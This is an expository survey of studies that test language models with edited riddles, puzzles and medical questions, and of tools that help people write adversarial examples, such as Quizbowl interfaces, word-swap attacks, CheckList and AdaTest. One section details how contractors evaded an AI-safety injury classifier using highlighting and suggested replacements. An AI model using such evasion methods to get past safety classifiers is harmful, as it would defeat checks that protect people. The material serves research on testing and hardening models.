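All ten models did worse on the easy versions. The drop ranged from 13 points for OpenAI's o3 (87.6% to 74.2%) to 62 for Gemini 1.5 Pro (79.4% to 17.5%). Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 93.8% to 62.9%. Even some of the right answers contained traces of the original problems. On the chameleon puzzle, o1 correctly answered yes, but it adapted the proof for the original puzzle and did not use the fact that the purple and yellow chameleons could pair off.

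Models from early 2026 still made this kind of mistake on riddles. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, took 30 riddles from the internet and removed the trick from each by changing a few words. In one original, a cowboy arrives on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is called Sunday. In the edited version he leaves on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. Nine models answered every riddle ten times with extended reasoning switched off, and 100 people answered six riddles each.

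| | Original riddles | Edited riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Average of nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

People found the edited riddles much easier than the originals, but every model did worse on them. In about 91% of the models' errors on edited riddles, the model had looked for a trick that was no longer there. Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly avoided this error, so not all 2026 models share the weakness. The other models might do better with extended reasoning. In Malek and colleagues' study, models that reasoned at length before answering generally did better on the unpuzzles than those that didn't, though they still made many errors.

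### Medical questions without the familiar answer

*Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* reports that GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 scored 95.6% to 97.2% on Japan's national medical examination. *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* examines how much such scores depend on a familiar right answer by replacing the right option in multiple-choice questions with *None of the other answers*. It used 68 questions for which clinicians had confirmed that this was now the right choice.

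All six models did worse. The most robust fell from 92.6% to 83.8%, and the least robust from 80.9% to 42.6%. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so we don't know whether the best models of 2026 would lose as much.

### Memory, apparent typos and harder questions

A model that fails on an edited item may be relying on a memorized original. To measure memorization, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of every original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the edited version. But Gemini 3.1 Pro solved far more of the edited riddles than Claude Opus 4.6 despite having memorized as many originals, so a model can memorize a riddle and still solve its edited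 version.

Rewording an edited item is another way to test whether a model is relying on memory. Malek and colleagues had o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrite 64 unpuzzles in a new setting with the same logic. In one, for example, the chameleons became fans of three football clubs. The researchers then checked the rewrites themselves.

| Model | Original puzzles | Unpuzzles | Reworded unpuzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
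| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |

All nine models in this comparison did better on the reworded versions, so the familiar wording caused some of the failures. It may not have caused all of them, since rewording recovered only 9 of the 27 points that o1 had lost. Perhaps o1 still recognised the type of puzzle or found some of the easy versions difficult.

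Alternatively, the model may notice the edit and take it for a mistake. Someone who asks how a cowboy could arrive on Sunday, stay one night and leave on Monday seems to have misremembered a riddle, since the question *How is this possible?* makes no sense otherwise. Answering the riddle they probably meant could be helpful. Fascendini and colleagues consider the related objection that it is rational to expect a trick in a question that looks like a riddle. They reply that the models still failed to check whether the question needed one.

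That is a fair criticism of the answers, but a model that notices an edit and corrects it as a typo has a different problem from one that doesn't notice it. The human results don't show which problem a model has, because the researchers excluded answers from people who knew the riddle, and the others had no original to restore. A tester can investigate by adding a sentence saying that the wording is deliberate, or by asking the model how the question differs from the well-known version. If the model then answers correctly, it was probably assuming that the user meant the well-known version. Rewording the question also helps, because an unfamiliar question doesn't look like a misquotation.

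Models may also do worse on an edited item because it is harder. Difficulty can't explain the results on unpuzzles, which the editors had made easier, or on the edited riddles, which people found easier, but it is a serious problem for the mathematics results. Huang, Guo and colleagues told their *MATH-Perturb* editors that the hard versions should require harder skills, and *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) also describes these edits as making the solutions more complex. When Huang's team read 20 wrong answers from each of two models, they attributed about 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorised methods or assumptions. Most of the errors had other causes, such as slips in calculation or missed cases. Testing models on a new problem that needs the same method as the hard edit, but resembles no known original, would show how much of the drop is due to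 difficulty.

The medical questions have a similar weakness. A student can often recognise a right answer without being sure the others are wrong, but choosing *None of the other answers* means ruling out every other option. Models may also have learned from real exams that this option is seldom correct. To separate these effects from memory, a clinician could write new questions in two versions, one that includes the right answer and one that replaces it with *None of the other answers*. If the switch lowered accuracy as much on these as on the published questions, memory of the originals would not be the main cause.

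## Editing words while watching the model respond

Some projects let testers see the target model's response after each edit to a text, unlike the people who wrote contrast sets, who did not see a model's answers while they edited. The screen may show only the model's answer, or also its confidence, the words that most influenced the answer and possible replacements for those words. In most of these experiments, the edits had to leave the right answer unchanged, unlike those in the previous section.

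### Showing testers the model's guesses

For *Trick Me If You Can*, Eric Wallace and colleagues recruited writers from Quizbowl, a competition in which players hear a paragraph of clues, ordered from obscure to easy, and interrupt once they know the answer. Obscure clues often don't stop a model, because they appear in old questions or on Wikipedia.

As a writer typed, the interface showed the model's five best guesses and the point in the question where it first got the answer right. Another panel highlighted the words that had most influenced the model. The writer tried to make the model answer wrongly, or at least late. Writers had no time limit and could submit a question even if they hadn't beaten the model.

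In the paper's worked example, the answer is Johannes Brahms. The first draft mentions Karl Ferdinand Pohl, whose name appears on Brahms's Wikipedia page, and the model answers correctly. The writer then describes Pohl as the archivist of the Vienna Musikverein instead of naming him, and the model guesses Chopin. Later the model recognises the title *Variations on a Theme by Haydn*, so the writer gives the title in German.

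In the first round, writers faced a search system that matched words in the question against stored text. In the second, writers faced either it or a small neural network. In all, 115 writers produced 1,213 questions, 807 of them against the search system.

A different neural network, which the questions had not been written to fool, answered 54.1% of ordinary questions but only 32.4% of the first-round questions. People found the new questions no harder. In a trial with 60 of them and 60 from a national high-school championship, players answered 89.7% of the new questions and 84.2% of the others. That difference could be due to chance, but the players also interrupted the new questions significantly earlier. A stronger system had beaten a team of experts 475–200 on ordinary questions but lost 300–30 to a team of similar ability on first-round questions.

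Questions that fooled the search system usually fooled the neural networks too, but questions written to fool the neural network hardly affected the search system. The network was easily distracted. In a question about Tiananmen Square, for example, it stopped recognising a familiar clue when the writer added an unfamiliar one about "the history of shaving", a joking name for a poster showing Communist leaders from the bearded Marx to the clean-shaven Mao. Such failures reveal more about that network than about question answering in general.

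The researchers classified the techniques in a sample of 100 questions, some of which used more than one. Writers most often paraphrased a familiar clue (38%), added clues that were missing from the models' sources (26%) or required several steps of reasoning (25%). One multi-step question asked for the man whose memorial was the site of the "I Have a Dream" speech, and the model answered Martin Luther King Jr. instead of Abraham Lincoln. Writers also combined separate known facts (15%), misled the model about the type of answer (7%) or required logic or arithmetic (5%).

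In the editing records, highlighting helped some writers fool the model but not others. One writer saw *ellipse* and *parabola* highlighted, replaced the phrase containing them with a formula, and changed the model's answer from *conic section* to *sphere*. Another repeatedly edited the highlighted words, never fooled the neural network and gave up. In interviews, several writers said the interface was most useful for exposing overused clues. One had not realised that a clue about Kraków becoming a free city would give away the Congress of Vienna. But the study had no comparison group writing without the interface, so it can't show how many extra model failures the interface produced.

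### Swapping words without changing the meaning

Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, gave testers much less freedom. They asked 43 crowdworkers to make RoBERTa misjudge the sentiment of film reviews by replacing single words, without adding or deleting any. The interface coloured each word by its influence and showed the model's new prediction after every change. Testers had to submit at least 15 rounds of changes for each review.

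The success rate depended heavily on the rules. In practice tasks, testers fooled the model with 80% of the reviews they wrote from scratch, and with 86% of existing reviews when they could swap words without regard to meaning. When they had to preserve the sentiment and grammar, they succeeded on only 48.8% of 170 reviews. Academic researchers who tried the restricted task did worse.

Other crowdworkers then rated the edited reviews and versions of the same reviews produced by four algorithms that replace words automatically. The table's fourth column is the product of the second and third, an estimate of how many of the original reviews led to a valid failure. The estimate is approximate because the researchers left out reviews that the raters found exactly neutral.

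| Who edited | Reviews that fooled the model | Of those, sentiment preserved | Estimated valid failures | Average attempts per valid failure | Reviews with added grammar errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 28% | 10.9 | 34.7% |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 92% | 515 | 56.5% |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | 82% | 140,956 | 22.4% |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 35% | 293 | 92.4% |
| Genetic | 38.2% | 86% | 33% | 3,558 | 37.1% |

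The best algorithms found about three times as many valid failures as people did. Among successful edits that preserved the sentiment, raters found no reliable difference in naturalness between the human versions and any algorithm's. Reviews with more replaced words tended to read less naturally.

People's main advantage was that they needed so few attempts. However, the count of 10.9 excludes the model runs needed to colour the words, roughly one per word, so a 200-word review takes about 200 runs before the tester changes anything. Testers also spent an average of 111 minutes on four reviews, or more than an hour and a half per valid failure, although some very slow sessions probably inflated the average.

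The sentiment ratings may also make the algorithms look better than they are. One reviewer called a film one of the *dullest* ever. TextFooler changed the word to *neatest* and SememePSO to *deepest*, yet raters still considered both versions very negative, presumably because the rest of the review was. The edits preserved the overall sentiment but not the meaning of the sentence. A tester who wants to know whether a model understands a particular sentence needs a stricter check than sentiment ratings.

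Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin (2022), in *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples*, used the same data to study how people chose their words. People's replacements were typically about half as common as the original words, while TextFooler's were about a twelfth as common. People also chose closer synonyms than three of the four algorithms did, and were somewhat more likely to replace words that express feeling.

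Testers preferred to edit the beginning and end of a review, but edits there did not affect the model more than edits in the middle. Their first few changes had the largest effect, and the effect dropped sharply after about the sixth, so requiring 15 rounds was probably wasteful. However, a study of 170 film reviews is too small to set a general limit.

### What highlighted words add

It is unclear how much the crowdworkers used the colours. A word's influence was almost unrelated to how early they replaced it (a correlation of −0.05), but they were more likely to fool the model when they replaced influential words (0.26). Mozes and colleagues conclude that people tend to use a word's influence, though the crowdworkers could have picked influential words without looking at the colours.

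Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, tested highlighting against a control group. Participants had three minutes to edit a hotel review so that a fake-review detector became less confident in its verdict. They could rephrase the review but not change the experience it described. Some groups saw highlights on the practice reviews, but after every two of these, everyone edited a test review without highlights.

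Against a simple model that weighs individual words, participants changed the verdict on 36.7% of practice reviews with highlights, compared with 8.2% in the control group. On the test reviews, the figures were 16.0% and 15.0%, though those who had practised with highlights lowered the model's confidence slightly more, by 8.9 points compared with 5.9. Seeing the highlights helped participants a lot with the review they were editing, but they learned little that they could use on later reviews.

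BERT combines words in more complicated ways, and practising with two popular highlighting methods did not help participants lower its confidence on the test reviews. They did better after seeing the words that generally pushed the verdict one way or the other, which Arora and colleagues got from a simple model trained to imitate BERT. A general list of words may be easier to remember than different highlights for each review.

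### Suggested replacements when failures are rare

Highlighting shows a tester where to edit, and *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) added suggestions for what to write. The target was a classifier built at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. It read three sentences of a story and a proposed fourth, and had to reject the fourth if it introduced an injury. Contractors rewrote violent examples until the classifier accepted them.

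The contractors' tool highlighted influential words. Clicking a word opened a list of replacements from a language model that fills in blanks. The tool ranked the replacements by how much each would lower the classifier's estimate that the text described an injury. Contractors could also type their own changes.

The researchers retrained the classifier on failures that contractors found by hand, automatic paraphrases of those failures, and failures that contractors found with the tool. They then measured how long it took to find a new failure. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

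| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 20 minutes (16–24) | 13 minutes (12–14) |
| After retraining | 44 minutes (31–67) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

The tool reduced the time taken by 35% before retraining and 41% after. Contractors also said the work was much more frustrating without it. Because the tool combined highlighting with suggestions, the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

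Many of the failures were doubtful cases, especially after retraining. In one, a character promises to send a text message about the weather if he manages to wound someone, and the fourth sentence is a message predicting snow. When two people independently judged the contractors' examples, they disagreed on 10.2% of them, compared with 0.39% of ordinary examples. One of the researchers using the same tool needed about an hour to find a blatant failure, in which a character's heart explodes and he dies instantly. Minutes per failure is therefore misleading unless organisers also record how serious each failure is.

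Retraining made no clear difference on ordinary story text, where every version of the classifier missed only two or three of 2,447 injuries. Those numbers are too small to compare the versions usefully, but they show that a classifier can become harder to attack without becoming measurably more accurate in normal use.

### Letting an algorithm edit and people choose

*Towards Stronger Adversarial Baselines Through Human-AI Collaboration* (You and Lowd, 2022) compared several ways of dividing the editing between people and algorithms. In a cheerful film review, an algorithm changed *Pabst Blue Ribbon beer* to *Pabst disconsolate Ribbon beer*, which made the model classify the review as negative. A person edited the place the algorithm had chosen but wrote *Pabst cheap beer*, and the model made the same mistake. In the pilot, edits made with highlights or suggestions fooled the model more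 often than unaided edits and took less effort. But You and Lowd made and rated all 532 examples themselves, so the results are only a reason to run a proper study.

People can also leave all the editing to algorithms and only judge the results. Cao, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts*, did this for Tibetan news headlines and short opinion texts:

1. Three algorithms replaced syllables or words to fool a Tibetan version of BERT. One chose replacements with similar meanings, one chose replacements that fitted the context, and one chose syllables that looked alike.
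2. A program discarded any text with an edit distance of more than 10% of its length.
3. Three people compared each remaining text with the original and scored its similarity in appearance and meaning from 1 to 5.
4. The text entered the test set only if all three gave it a 4 or 5.

Three other models, from the CINO family, then averaged 56% to 57% accuracy on the test set. Judging an edit is quicker than inventing one, which matters for a language with few available testers. But many automatic edits are unusable. Cao and colleagues cite an English project in which about 90% of them changed the meaning or divided the annotators, and they report the same problem in Tibetan. At that rate, people would have to read ten edits to keep one, unless a program discarded many of the bad ones first.

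The failures are also limited to those the algorithms' edits can cause, and none of the three algorithms could have written the question about the Lincoln Memorial. A similarity score doesn't establish that the right answer stayed the same, because a small change can reverse an opinion. The judges saw the original alongside the edit, so they may have understood a garbled word that would puzzle someone who saw only the edited text.

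### How edits go wrong

A tester who watches a score fall is constantly tempted to change the meaning a little more. Swaps that may each seem harmless can together make a negative review neutral or remove an injury from a story. This probably helps explain why 42% of the crowdworkers' apparent successes on film reviews did not keep their original sentiment. Edits made by algorithms can also change the meaning. Tonni, Faustini and Dras, in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, cite a study of nine algorithms in which people were likely to mislabel more than a quarter of the examples from five of them.

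Altered text can also be worded oddly, even when it keeps its meaning. TextFooler, for example, turned *american teen comedies* into *usa childish comedies*. Readers don't always notice. When Tonni and colleagues asked people to rate film reviews from 1 (certainly written by a human) to 5 (certainly altered by a computer), the originals averaged 2.05 and the altered ones 2.42. In the study of nine algorithms, by contrast, people judged 60% of altered texts and 21% of originals to be computer-altered. The two studies asked different questions about different texts, so neither gives a general detection rate.

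Suggested replacements can make the wording worse. Ziegler and colleagues published a log of one 23-minute session. The tester started with a soldier looking for a survivor through binoculars and losing sight of her in the rubble. After many suggested replacements, the soldier "lost glimpses of him because of the overgrowth". The estimated probability of an injury fell from 67% to 0.6%, rose to 7.2% when the tester added a clause by hand, and fell again after more suggestions. A failure on such a text may show only that the classifier handles strange prose badly. Rewriting the text in normal English and testing it again would show whether the wording caused the failure.

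Highlighting can narrow a tester's search. In the hotel-review experiment, more than 40% of all edits were to highlighted words. Highlights mark the words that influence the model, so they are a poor guide to words that it wrongly ignores. The sentiment systems in the 2017 contest often ignored *hardly*, and a highlighter might well have left that word unmarked. None of these studies counted how many such failures testers missed. Organisers could check for them by switching the highlights off for some tasks, or by asking testers to edit only unmarked words.

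### Working with a closed chat model

The targets in these experiments were small models that the researchers could run themselves. Many current chat models are available only through a company's service, and a tester may see nothing but the text of the reply. Some aids still work under those conditions.

| Aid | With a chat model that returns only text |
|---|---|
| Live answers | Work as before |
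| Confidence scores | The tester can ask the same question repeatedly and count the right answers |
| Highlights calculated from the model's internal workings | Unavailable |
| Highlights found by deleting one word at a time | Possible, but slow and imprecise |
| Replacements ranked by their effect | Another program can suggest words, but each one needs testing on the chat model |
| General list of giveaway words | Possible for classification, by training a simple model to imitate the chat model's answers |
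| Search for overused clues | Works, because it doesn't involve the chat model |

Some of these aids require many model calls when each test is repeated. If a tester deletes each word of a 50-word question in turn and runs every version ten times, one set of highlights takes 500 calls. Deleting whole phrases takes fewer calls and is often precise enough. The tester can also ask the model which words influenced its response, but its explanation may be wrong and needs to be tested.

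Search is probably the most worthwhile aid for questions of fact, since it exposes the overused clues that the Quizbowl writers wanted to know about. A later trivia project, *How the Advent of Ubiquitous Large Language Models both Stymie and Turbocharge* (2024), used explanations from a search system to help writers find questions that language models would answer wrongly, and also tried the questions on ChatGPT. The writers' skill still mattered, as 57% of the questions by trivia experts were acceptable, compared with 38% of those by college students.

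A tester can also use highlights from an open model, or have a chat model draft whole questions, which the next section covers. The open model's highlights may point to weaknesses that the closed model doesn't share, just as the Quizbowl questions written against the neural network had little effect on the search system. The tester therefore has to run every promising edit on the closed model.

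## Suggestions written by a language model during the session

A language model can suggest single words to a tester or draft a whole test. A model that drafts tests is called the generator. Starting texts from a dataset exist before the session, but a generator can base its drafts on what the tester has just written and how the target model has just answered. Testers find failures much faster with this help, but it is less clear how much of the search they still do themselves.

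### Drafting questions for crowdworkers

Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021), in *Models in the Loop*, tested generators that they called Generative Annotation Assistants. As in *Beat the AI*, crowdworkers wrote questions about Wikipedia passages, this time five for each passage. With an assistant, they worked like this:

1. The tester marks an answer. In a passage about the Bruins ice hockey team, it might be *105.4 mph*, the speed of a record shot by the team's captain.
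2. The tester presses a button, and the generator drafts a question that should have this answer.
3. The tester accepts the draft, edits it, asks for another or writes a question without help.

From there the work followed the basic loop, with three other people checking each question.

The generator was BART, a language model that the researchers trained to write questions. The target was a version of ELECTRA trained on SQuAD, AdversarialQA (the adversarial questions collected for *Beat the AI*) and machine-written questions. It ranked first on Dynabench's question-answering leaderboard at the time. Testers earned the same basic pay in every setting, and those writing against the model got a bonus for each validated failure. They could also submit questions that the model answered correctly.

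The researchers trained one generator on SQuAD, one on AdversarialQA and one on both. They also compared three ways of choosing which drafts to show first:

- **Likelihood:** the drafts that the generator itself rates as most probable, which tend to be simple and well formed.
- **Adversarial:** the drafts on which the target model's answer has the least overlap with the marked answer.
- **Uncertainty:** the drafts on which the target model is least confident of its answer.

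The study compared twenty settings. In two, testers worked without an assistant, writing ordinary questions in one and trying to beat the model in the other. In three, an assistant suggested questions to testers who were writing ordinary ones. In the other fifteen, it suggested questions to testers who were trying to beat the model, and in six of those it also suggested answers. Each setting produced 2,000 questions. The researchers assigned workers to settings at random, so the comparison is more reliable than one between separate projects.

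The table shows results for testers who were trying to beat the model. The assistants in these rows had learned from AdversarialQA.

| Help for the tester | Median time per question | Validated model error rate | Time per validated failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5 seconds | 1.86% | 4,863 seconds |
| Drafts chosen by likelihood | 54.2 seconds | 3.09% | 2,458 seconds |
| Drafts chosen by uncertainty | 72.1 seconds | 5.20% | 1,776 seconds |
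| Drafts chosen adversarially | 63.9 seconds | 6.30% | 1,262 seconds |
| Suggested answers, drafts chosen by likelihood | 38.5 seconds | 5.63% | 988 seconds |
| Suggested answers, drafts chosen by uncertainty | 49.9 seconds | 7.80% | 854 seconds |
| Suggested answers, drafts chosen adversarially | 44.2 seconds | 9.46% | 668 seconds |

Adversarially chosen drafts more than tripled the error rate without making the work much slower. Adding suggested answers raised the rate by another half and cut the time per question by almost a third.

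### What 40 hours of testing produces

At the reported times per validated failure, 40 hours of testers' time (144,000 seconds) would yield about 30 failures without help, 114 with adversarially chosen drafts, and 216 with suggested answers as well.

Estimating the number of failures from the median time per question and the error rate gives too high a figure. Without help, 61.5 seconds divided by 1.86% is about 3,300 seconds per failure, which would predict 44 failures instead of 30. With drafts and answers, the same calculation predicts 308 instead of 216. This is probably because a few questions took very long, which hardly affects the median but adds to the time the organiser has to pay for.

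The 40 hours don't include checking. If three people check every question, as in this study, unaided testing requires about 160 judgements per validated failure, and testing with drafts and suggested answers requires about 32. An organiser who checks only the questions that the model seems to get wrong will need far fewer judgements in both cases.

### Mixed results for training

The researchers also trained a new copy of ELECTRA on each set of 2,000 questions and tested it on several others. The scores are F1, and the last column is an average over the twelve question-answering datasets in the MRQA collection.

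| Questions used for training | SQuAD | Questions written against BiDAF | Against BERT | Against RoBERTa | MRQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no help | 85.7 | 43.5 | 28.3 | 21.1 | 52.0 |
| Adversarial, no help | 85.0 | 53.0 | 34.2 | 26.9 | 58.8 |
| Adversarially chosen drafts | 83.3 | 49.4 | 34.9 | 28.1 | 56.7 |
| Adversarially chosen drafts, suggested answers | 83.9 | 48.7 | 36.2 | 30.3 | 55.2 |
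| Drafts chosen by likelihood, suggested answers | 83.8 | 49.7 | 40.3 | 30.7 | 55.9 |

The drafts helped on the hardest questions, those written against BERT and RoBERTa. On MRQA and the questions written against BiDAF, all fifteen assisted settings did worse than adversarial writing without help. Adding 2,000 SQuAD questions to each training set removed most of this disadvantage. Training on the questions in the last row then gave a score of 59.7 on MRQA, compared with 60.1 for unaided adversarial questions, and still led by more than nine points on the questions written against BERT.

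Drafts chosen by likelihood produced fewer failures than adversarially chosen ones, but gave better results on four of the five tests when used for training. Bartolo and colleagues treat the error rate as a sign of how diverse the questions are. This is weak evidence, because a generator could raise the rate by repeating one successful trick across passages.

### Are testers discovering failures or checking them?

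With adversarial selection, the program has already run the draft questions through the target model and put the ones with the worst results first, so the tester may only have to decide whether a question is fair. When the program also suggests the answer, the job is even closer to checking, and Bartolo and colleagues compare it to validation.

Results from the settings in which testers wrote ordinary questions, with no model to beat, support this objection. Without help, 0.63% of their questions were validated failures. The rate was 0.62% with drafts chosen by likelihood and 4.02% with drafts chosen adversarially. The latter is more than twice the rate for unaided testers who were trying to beat the model (1.86%). Most of the failures found with adversarially chosen drafts must therefore have come from the program's selection of those drafts.

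Preselection can't explain the whole benefit, because choosing drafts by likelihood doesn't use the target model. When testers were trying to beat the model, drafts chosen this way still raised the error rate from 1.86% to 3.09%, and to 5.63% with suggested answers. The generator's training seems to have mattered, since a generator trained only on SQuAD raised the rate to just 2.25%, while the more successful one was trained on questions that had fooled earlier models. Its drafts probably reused tricks that earlier testers had discovered.

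The testers also did more than approve drafts. Without suggested answers, they requested an average of 0.73 drafts per question, so they must have written at least 27% of their questions without requesting one. Even when the program put the most difficult drafts first, only about 6% of the finished questions were validated failures. In some cases, the model could probably answer every draft. In others, it may have failed because the draft was faulty, then succeeded once the tester repaired it.

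The paper doesn't report how many drafts testers accepted unchanged. Organisers can tell who discovered each failure if they save every draft, the model's answer to it and the final question.

| What the records show | Main source of the failure |
|---|---|
| The model already failed on the draft, and the tester accepted it | The program |
| The model answered the draft correctly, but failed after the tester's edit | The tester, working from the program's idea |
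| The tester requested no draft | The tester |
| The model failed on a faulty draft, and still failed after the tester repaired it | Both |

Whether a person or a language model wrote a prompt may not matter to a developer who wants failures to fix. It matters more to someone who wants to know what kinds of failure exist, because a tester who only chooses among the model's drafts can't find a weakness that none of them tests.

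### Templates and lists of abilities: CheckList

Bartolo and colleagues' generator drafted one question at a time for one passage, but a tester who wants to know how a model handles negation in general needs many related examples. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method for producing such examples. It later became a standard comparison for tools in which a model proposes tests.

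CheckList gives the tester a table to fill in. Each row is an ability, such as handling negation, names, typing errors or the order of events. Each column is a type of test:

| Type of test | What the tester does | Example for sentiment classification |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | Writes simple examples with known answers | *The food is not poor* should be positive or neutral |
| Invariance | Makes a change that should not affect the answer | Replacing one city with another should leave the sentiment the same |
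| Directional expectation | Makes a change that should move the answer in a known direction, if at all | Adding *You are lame* should not make a message more positive |

To get many examples, the tester writes a template with blanks, such as *I [negation] [positive verb] the [thing]*, and a list of words for each blank. A program then produces every combination, so three negations, four verbs and ten things make 120 sentences. The language model RoBERTa can suggest words to fill the blanks. For *I really ___ the flight*, it suggested *enjoyed*, *liked*, *loved* and *regret*, which the tester would sort into positive and negative lists.

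Ribeiro and colleagues used this method on commercial sentiment classifiers from Microsoft, Google and Amazon in late 2019. Each failed on at least 90% of sentences like *I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't*. The researchers also spent about five hours with the team responsible for Microsoft's classifier, who had already tested it extensively. The team thought of about 30 tests, had time to build about 20, and found many bugs it hadn't known about.

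To measure what each part of the method contributes, the researchers asked 18 people with experience in language processing to test a version of BERT that judged whether two questions meant the same thing. Each person had two hours, including time for instructions.

| Average per person | No guidance | List of abilities | List of abilities and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
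| Examples per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Abilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs worth investigating | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the improvement came from the list of abilities. Templates and word suggestions multiplied the number of examples by about forty but added less than one bug per person, and with six people in each group, that difference in bugs could easily be due to chance. An organiser might therefore try giving testers such a list before paying for a generator.

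### Tests that adapt to the model: AdaTest

A template keeps the same sentence structure however the target model responds. Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, replaced it with a language model that writes new tests based on the results so far. Their tool, AdaTest, works in rounds:

1. The tester opens a topic, such as negated praise, and enters a few example tests, which the target model may pass.
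2. The program selects about seven tests, favouring those that the model fails or nearly fails, and gives them to the generator as a list to continue. The generator was GPT-3.
3. The generator usually writes between 25 and 150 new tests.
4. The program runs all of them on the target model and puts the clearest apparent failures at the top.
5. The tester looks through the first few, accepts valid ones, ignores the rest and sorts the accepted tests into narrower topics.
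6. The accepted tests help determine what the generator writes in the next round.

In one session on Microsoft's sentiment classifier, a tester accepted a series of increasingly successful suggestions. The number is the classifier's confidence that the sentence was positive.

| Accepted suggestion | Confidence that it is positive |
|---|---|
| *This is not good* | 0% |
| *I didn't think the pizza was any good* | 28% |
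| *I didn't think the Thai escargot was good* | 60% |
| *I didn't think the eggs were very good* | 94% |

The tester recognised that all four sentences were negative, and the generator produced the wording that caused the error. But the sentences differ in several ways, so the cause is less clear than it would be with a minimal pair.

The tester has to judge the suggestions because many are invalid. When the topic was statements about identity that should not count as negative, the generator proposed *I am tired of being silenced*, which is negative. The classifier correctly labelled it negative, but the program listed this as a failure. The classifier also labelled another suggestion, *I am a racial minority*, as negative, which was a real error.

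Testers using AdaTest found many failures on topics where CheckList had found few. In the original CheckList study, Microsoft's classifier failed on only 4% of a test that included clear praise and 0% of a test of negated praise. With AdaTest, testers found that the classifier correctly labelled *I really liked this place* as positive but labelled *I really like this place* as neutral. A template written only in the past tense would have missed this error, however many places and verbs it contained.

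The same process could also confine a tester to a narrow part of a topic, because each round imitates the most successful tests of the last. To reduce this risk, Ribeiro and Lundberg designed the program to favor examples that differ from one another, add some randomness to the selection and sometimes skip a test that would otherwise always come first. The generator also writes only one new test at a time, since the items in a long list tend to converge on a single subject.

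### How much faster was AdaTest?

Ribeiro and Lundberg compared AdaTest with a different tool in each of their two main user studies.

| | Experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | 10 people with a background in machine learning | 24 people with no technical background |
| Target | Microsoft's sentiment classifier, and GPT-2 completing sentences | Perspective API, which detects toxic comments |
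| Comparison tool | CheckList, in a matching web page with live scores | A page like Dynabench's that updated the model's verdict at every keystroke |
| Time | 8 minutes per task with either tool | 5 minutes per topic with the comparison tool, then 10 with AdaTest |
| Failures per minute with AdaTest | About 5 times as many | About 10 times as many |

The expert and non-expert results come from different comparison tools, targets and tasks, so they don't mean that non-experts benefited twice as much. The expert result is more reliable because the researchers randomized the order of the tools and removed invalid tests and near-duplicates, and because a person found fewer failures with AdaTest than with CheckList in only one case.

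Non-experts always used AdaTest second, so they may have learned about the target model during the first five minutes. Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that learning could account for a factor of 2.5 at most, based on how much testers improved between their first and second topics with the comparison tool. Even then, AdaTest would have been about four times as fast.

The non-experts looked for acceptable political comments that the detector flagged as toxic. Half of them identified as progressive and half as conservative, and each wrote comments for both sides. Other people from the side each comment was written for then judged whether they could see themselves posting it. They approved about twice as many comments from writers on their own side. Even when a language model supplies the wording, testers who don't know a group well may accept suggestions that misrepresent it.

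Neither study separates the effect of the generator's suggestions from the effect of the program's search. AdaTest shows testers the worst results from dozens of tests it has already run, while people using the other tools had to think of each test or template themselves. The objection to adversarially chosen drafts therefore applies here too.

Limited evidence suggests that the failures also became more varied. A bilingual speaker with no technical background spent 20 minutes looking for English sentences that a commercial system translated into Portuguese with the wrong gender. They divided the time between AdaTest and a page like Dynabench's, and found 32 failures with AdaTest and 4 without it. The unaided attempts combined 15 subjects and 11 predicates, all about relatives and jobs. The failures found with AdaTest covered 30 subjects and 27 predicates, including *The woman with the red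 dress is my best friend*. The evidence comes from only one person, but counting subjects and predicates measures variety more directly than an error rate does.

AdaTest can also check whether a repair has worked. After the researchers trained a sentiment model to stop treating neutral statements about immigration as negative, it began labeling *I oppose the Muslim ban* as neutral. Another round of suggestions exposed this mistake, and they trained the model again. A fixed set of tests might have missed the mistake, because the model did not make it when the first tests were written.

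### Requests based on the tester's own ideas: AdaTest++

With AdaTest, a tester can steer the generator only by giving it examples. *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) presents AdaTest++, a version that lets testers make requests in ordinary language, such as *Write sentences about friendship*. AdaTest++ also shows all the topics as a tree and lets testers mark a result "Not sure".

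The researchers first watched six experts on algorithmic harms test a sentiment classifier. They drew on what they knew about models' weaknesses and formed hypotheses when something surprised them. After the classifier labeled *My best friend got married, but I wasn't invited* as positive, one expert suspected that it would make the same mistake whenever good news came before bad news.

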